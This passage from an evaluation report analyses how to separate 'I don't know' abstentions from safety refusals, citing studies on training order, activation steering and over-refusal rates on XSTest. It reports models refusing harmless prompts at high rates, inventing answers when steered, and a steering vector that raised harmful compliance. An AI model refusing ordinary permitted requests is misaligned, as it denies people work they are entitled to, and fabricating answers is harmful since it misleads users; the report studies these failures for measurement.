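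Pooling also hides why should-answer questions go unanswered. Over-refusal rises from 6% to 21%, and developers might respond by training the model to say "I don't know" less often. That would probably increase hallucination and leave the 32 safety refusals in place.

The tester can avoid both mistakes by recording the reason for every response without a definite answer:

- *Knowledge or information.* The response says that the model doesn't know, or that the question lacks an answer or a necessary detail. Only these responses count as abstention or over-refusal in the five-outcome table.
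- *Safety.* The response cites harm, the law or a usage policy.
- *Both.* The response says that Zorvaline doesn't exist and that the model wouldn't give a fatal dose anyway. The tester counts this as an abstention, because it identifies the actual problem, and notes the safety reason too.
- *No reason.* The response is only "I can't help with that." The tester should not infer the reason from the question's label, because that would credit the model with recognising a problem it may have missed.
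- *Blocked outside the model.* A separate classifier stopped the request or the response.

The last group needs its own count because retraining the model won't change it. Anthropic says the classifiers around Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) still block some harmless or borderline uses. The biology benchmark counts such blocks as refusals on safety grounds, and for its 15 should-refuse prompts it also counts empty responses as refusals. An empty response fits better under "broken". The TAIRC article adds another reason, that a human official has the authority to decide. A public body using a model might need to count those cases separately.

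The reason a model gives for refusing is not always the actual cause. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, showed that steering can change the reason a model gives for refusing the same prompt. The tester can check the cause by replacing the alarming word and asking again, as with the fatal and usual doses. If the model then invents an answer, it probably refused the original prompt on safety grounds, whatever reason it gave.

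### How training for one reason affects the other

Son and colleagues also trained three open models to decline for each reason. They used CRaFT, the fine-tuning method that removes training examples with conflicting labels, to train models to decline when they lack knowledge. The safety training used FalseReject's data, which is meant to teach models to refuse unsafe requests while still answering harmless ones that look similar. Each cell gives the share of TriviaQA questions the model answered correctly, then the share of XSTest's harmless prompts it refused.

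| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% / 26.4% | 45.3% / 35.3% | 68.2% / 82.8% |
| Knowledge only | 51.6% / 59.6% | 43.8% / 54.8% | 53.3% / 68.6% |
| Safety only | 48.5% / 12.4% | 39.5% / 20.4% | 45.5% / 79.6% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 57.5% / 15.2% | 44.8% / 18.2% | 67.5% / 32.4% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 42.2% / 74.8% | 41.1% / 65.8% | 43.6% / 84.2% |

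The second row is the most relevant to work on hallucination. Training Llama only to decline questions it couldn't answer more than doubled its refusals of harmless prompts. Qwen's refusals rose by about 20 points, while Gemma's fell. Some of the new refusals may have been "I don't know" answers rather than safety refusals, since XSTest includes questions such as what Harry Potter's criminal history is. The study's refusal rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

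Conversely, safety training alone lowered the share of TriviaQA questions the models answered correctly by 6 to 23 points and raised the share they declined by 15 to 30 points.

Models trained on safety before knowledge gave 4 to 24 points fewer correct answers than models trained in the reverse order, and scored 9 to 15 points lower on MMLU. The extra caution did not reliably prevent errors. With safety first, Llama gave fewer wrong answers on TriviaQA (8.3% compared with 12.0%), but Qwen and Gemma gave more. Mixing the two datasets in one training run kept refusals of harmless prompts fairly low, at 16% to 36%, but the models answered fewer TriviaQA questions correctly than with knowledge first.

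Son and colleagues suggest that safety training broadly suppresses answering when knowledge training follows it. A simpler explanation for the XSTest results is that the last training stage has the most influence, since knowledge training alone raised refusals in two models and safety training alone lowered them in all three. That doesn't explain why the safety-first versions of Llama and Qwen did worse on MMLU than the versions with either kind of training alone.

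The exact figures warrant some caution because they have no margins of error and some of the starting values are odd. Untrained Gemma refused a larger share of XSTest's harmless prompts than of its harmful ones (78%). Untrained Llama refused every harmful XSTest prompt but only 21% of the harmful requests in another set, AdvBench. Still, putting knowledge first gave more correct answers and fewer refusals of harmless prompts in all three models.

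The wording of training examples can also affect over-refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on safety examples that either opened with a stock refusal or contained only the explanation of the danger. The model complied with 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts when trained with the stock refusals and 71% when trained on the explanations alone. Removing the stock refusals left compliance with harmful requests at 2% on AdvBench but raised it from 2% to 6% on another set. R-Tuning also repeats a stock phrase, "I don't know", so it might teach a similar reliance on surface cues, but Kim and Kim tested only safety examples.

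### What the two kinds of refusal share inside the model

Son and colleagues wrote 213 sets of four similar questions to study the overlap directly. One set might consist of requests for the phone numbers of an invented character, a private resident, the Library of Congress and the management office of the user's own building. A model should decline the first for lack of knowledge and the second for privacy, and answer the other two.

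For each reason, they calculated a direction from average activations, as Lavi and colleagues did for unanswerable questions. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A classifier trained on the safety questions was 80% to 86% accurate on the knowledge questions, but one trained on the knowledge questions was only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety questions, where guessing would give 50%. The sets exclude cases where any of the six models failed to behave as intended, so the results describe only successful refusals.

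Itai and colleagues found much less overlap in Qwen3-4B. The similarity was 0.19 between missing knowledge and safety, 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and safety. Random directions in that model would typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is real but small. The studies chose layers differently. Son and colleagues also matched the subject of their knowledge and safety questions, which probably makes the directions more alike.

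Even a small overlap had visible effects when Itai and colleagues steered the model. They calculated each direction from 64 slot-flipped pairs, tested it on 128 other pairs for each reason to decline, and sampled three responses per question. At some middle layers, steering towards abstention made the model decline more ambiguous questions and more questions about invented things. The unsteered model already declined every harmful request, so that rate could not rise. For each of the three reasons, steering also made the model decline more of the questions it should have answered.

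Steering along the missing-knowledge direction changed abstention due to safety and ambiguity, and steering along the safety direction changed abstention due to missing knowledge and ambiguity. Of the other two reasons, the ambiguity direction affected only missing knowledge. In one case, reducing the safety direction led the model to invent an actress for a film character it had previously said it didn't recognise. Itai and colleagues warn that a change meant to reduce excessive abstention could accidentally weaken safety refusals.

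The evidence for these cross-effects comes from only two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B, tested in English. The test questions come from the same construction process as the directions. The judge recorded only whether the model abstained, so some of the abstentions that safety steering adds on invented names could be safety refusals. Itai and colleagues also did not measure whether the remaining answers were correct.

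An early case shows why that last measurement is needed. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) amplified one refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini. At the milder of two settings, refusals of unsafe prompts on the Wild Guard test rose from 58% to 91%, but refusals of safe prompts also rose, from 6% to 41%. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 69% to 59% because the model gave more wrong answers, not because it refused any of the questions.

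Steering a model for an unrelated purpose can also weaken its safety. Aravindan and colleagues found that a steering vector meant to make Qwen2.5 7B more willing to accept correction raised its compliance with harmful requests from 28.7% to 45.0%.

### Safety rates to report

Developers who claim to have reduced hallucination should therefore report three further results for the model before and after the change:

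- the share of harmless look-alike prompts that it refuses;
- the shares of matching harmful prompts that it refuses and that it answers harmfully;
- the number of safety refusals among the should-answer and should-abstain questions in the main test.

The second item needs two rates because a response that doesn't refuse may still be useless. For this reason, *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) labels refusal and harm separately on XSTest. Judges can also disagree about what is harmful, so *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) uses two judges from different model families and analyses their disagreements.

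Instructions in the prompt need these checks as much as training does, since adding a safety instruction made the models in OR-Bench refuse more of both the toxic and the harmless prompts. Developers should test the whole product, including any outside classifier, and decide in advance the largest increase they will accept in the rate of each kind of failure. XSTest alone may be too small for checking a strict limit, because with 250 harmless prompts and a refusal rate of 15%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way.
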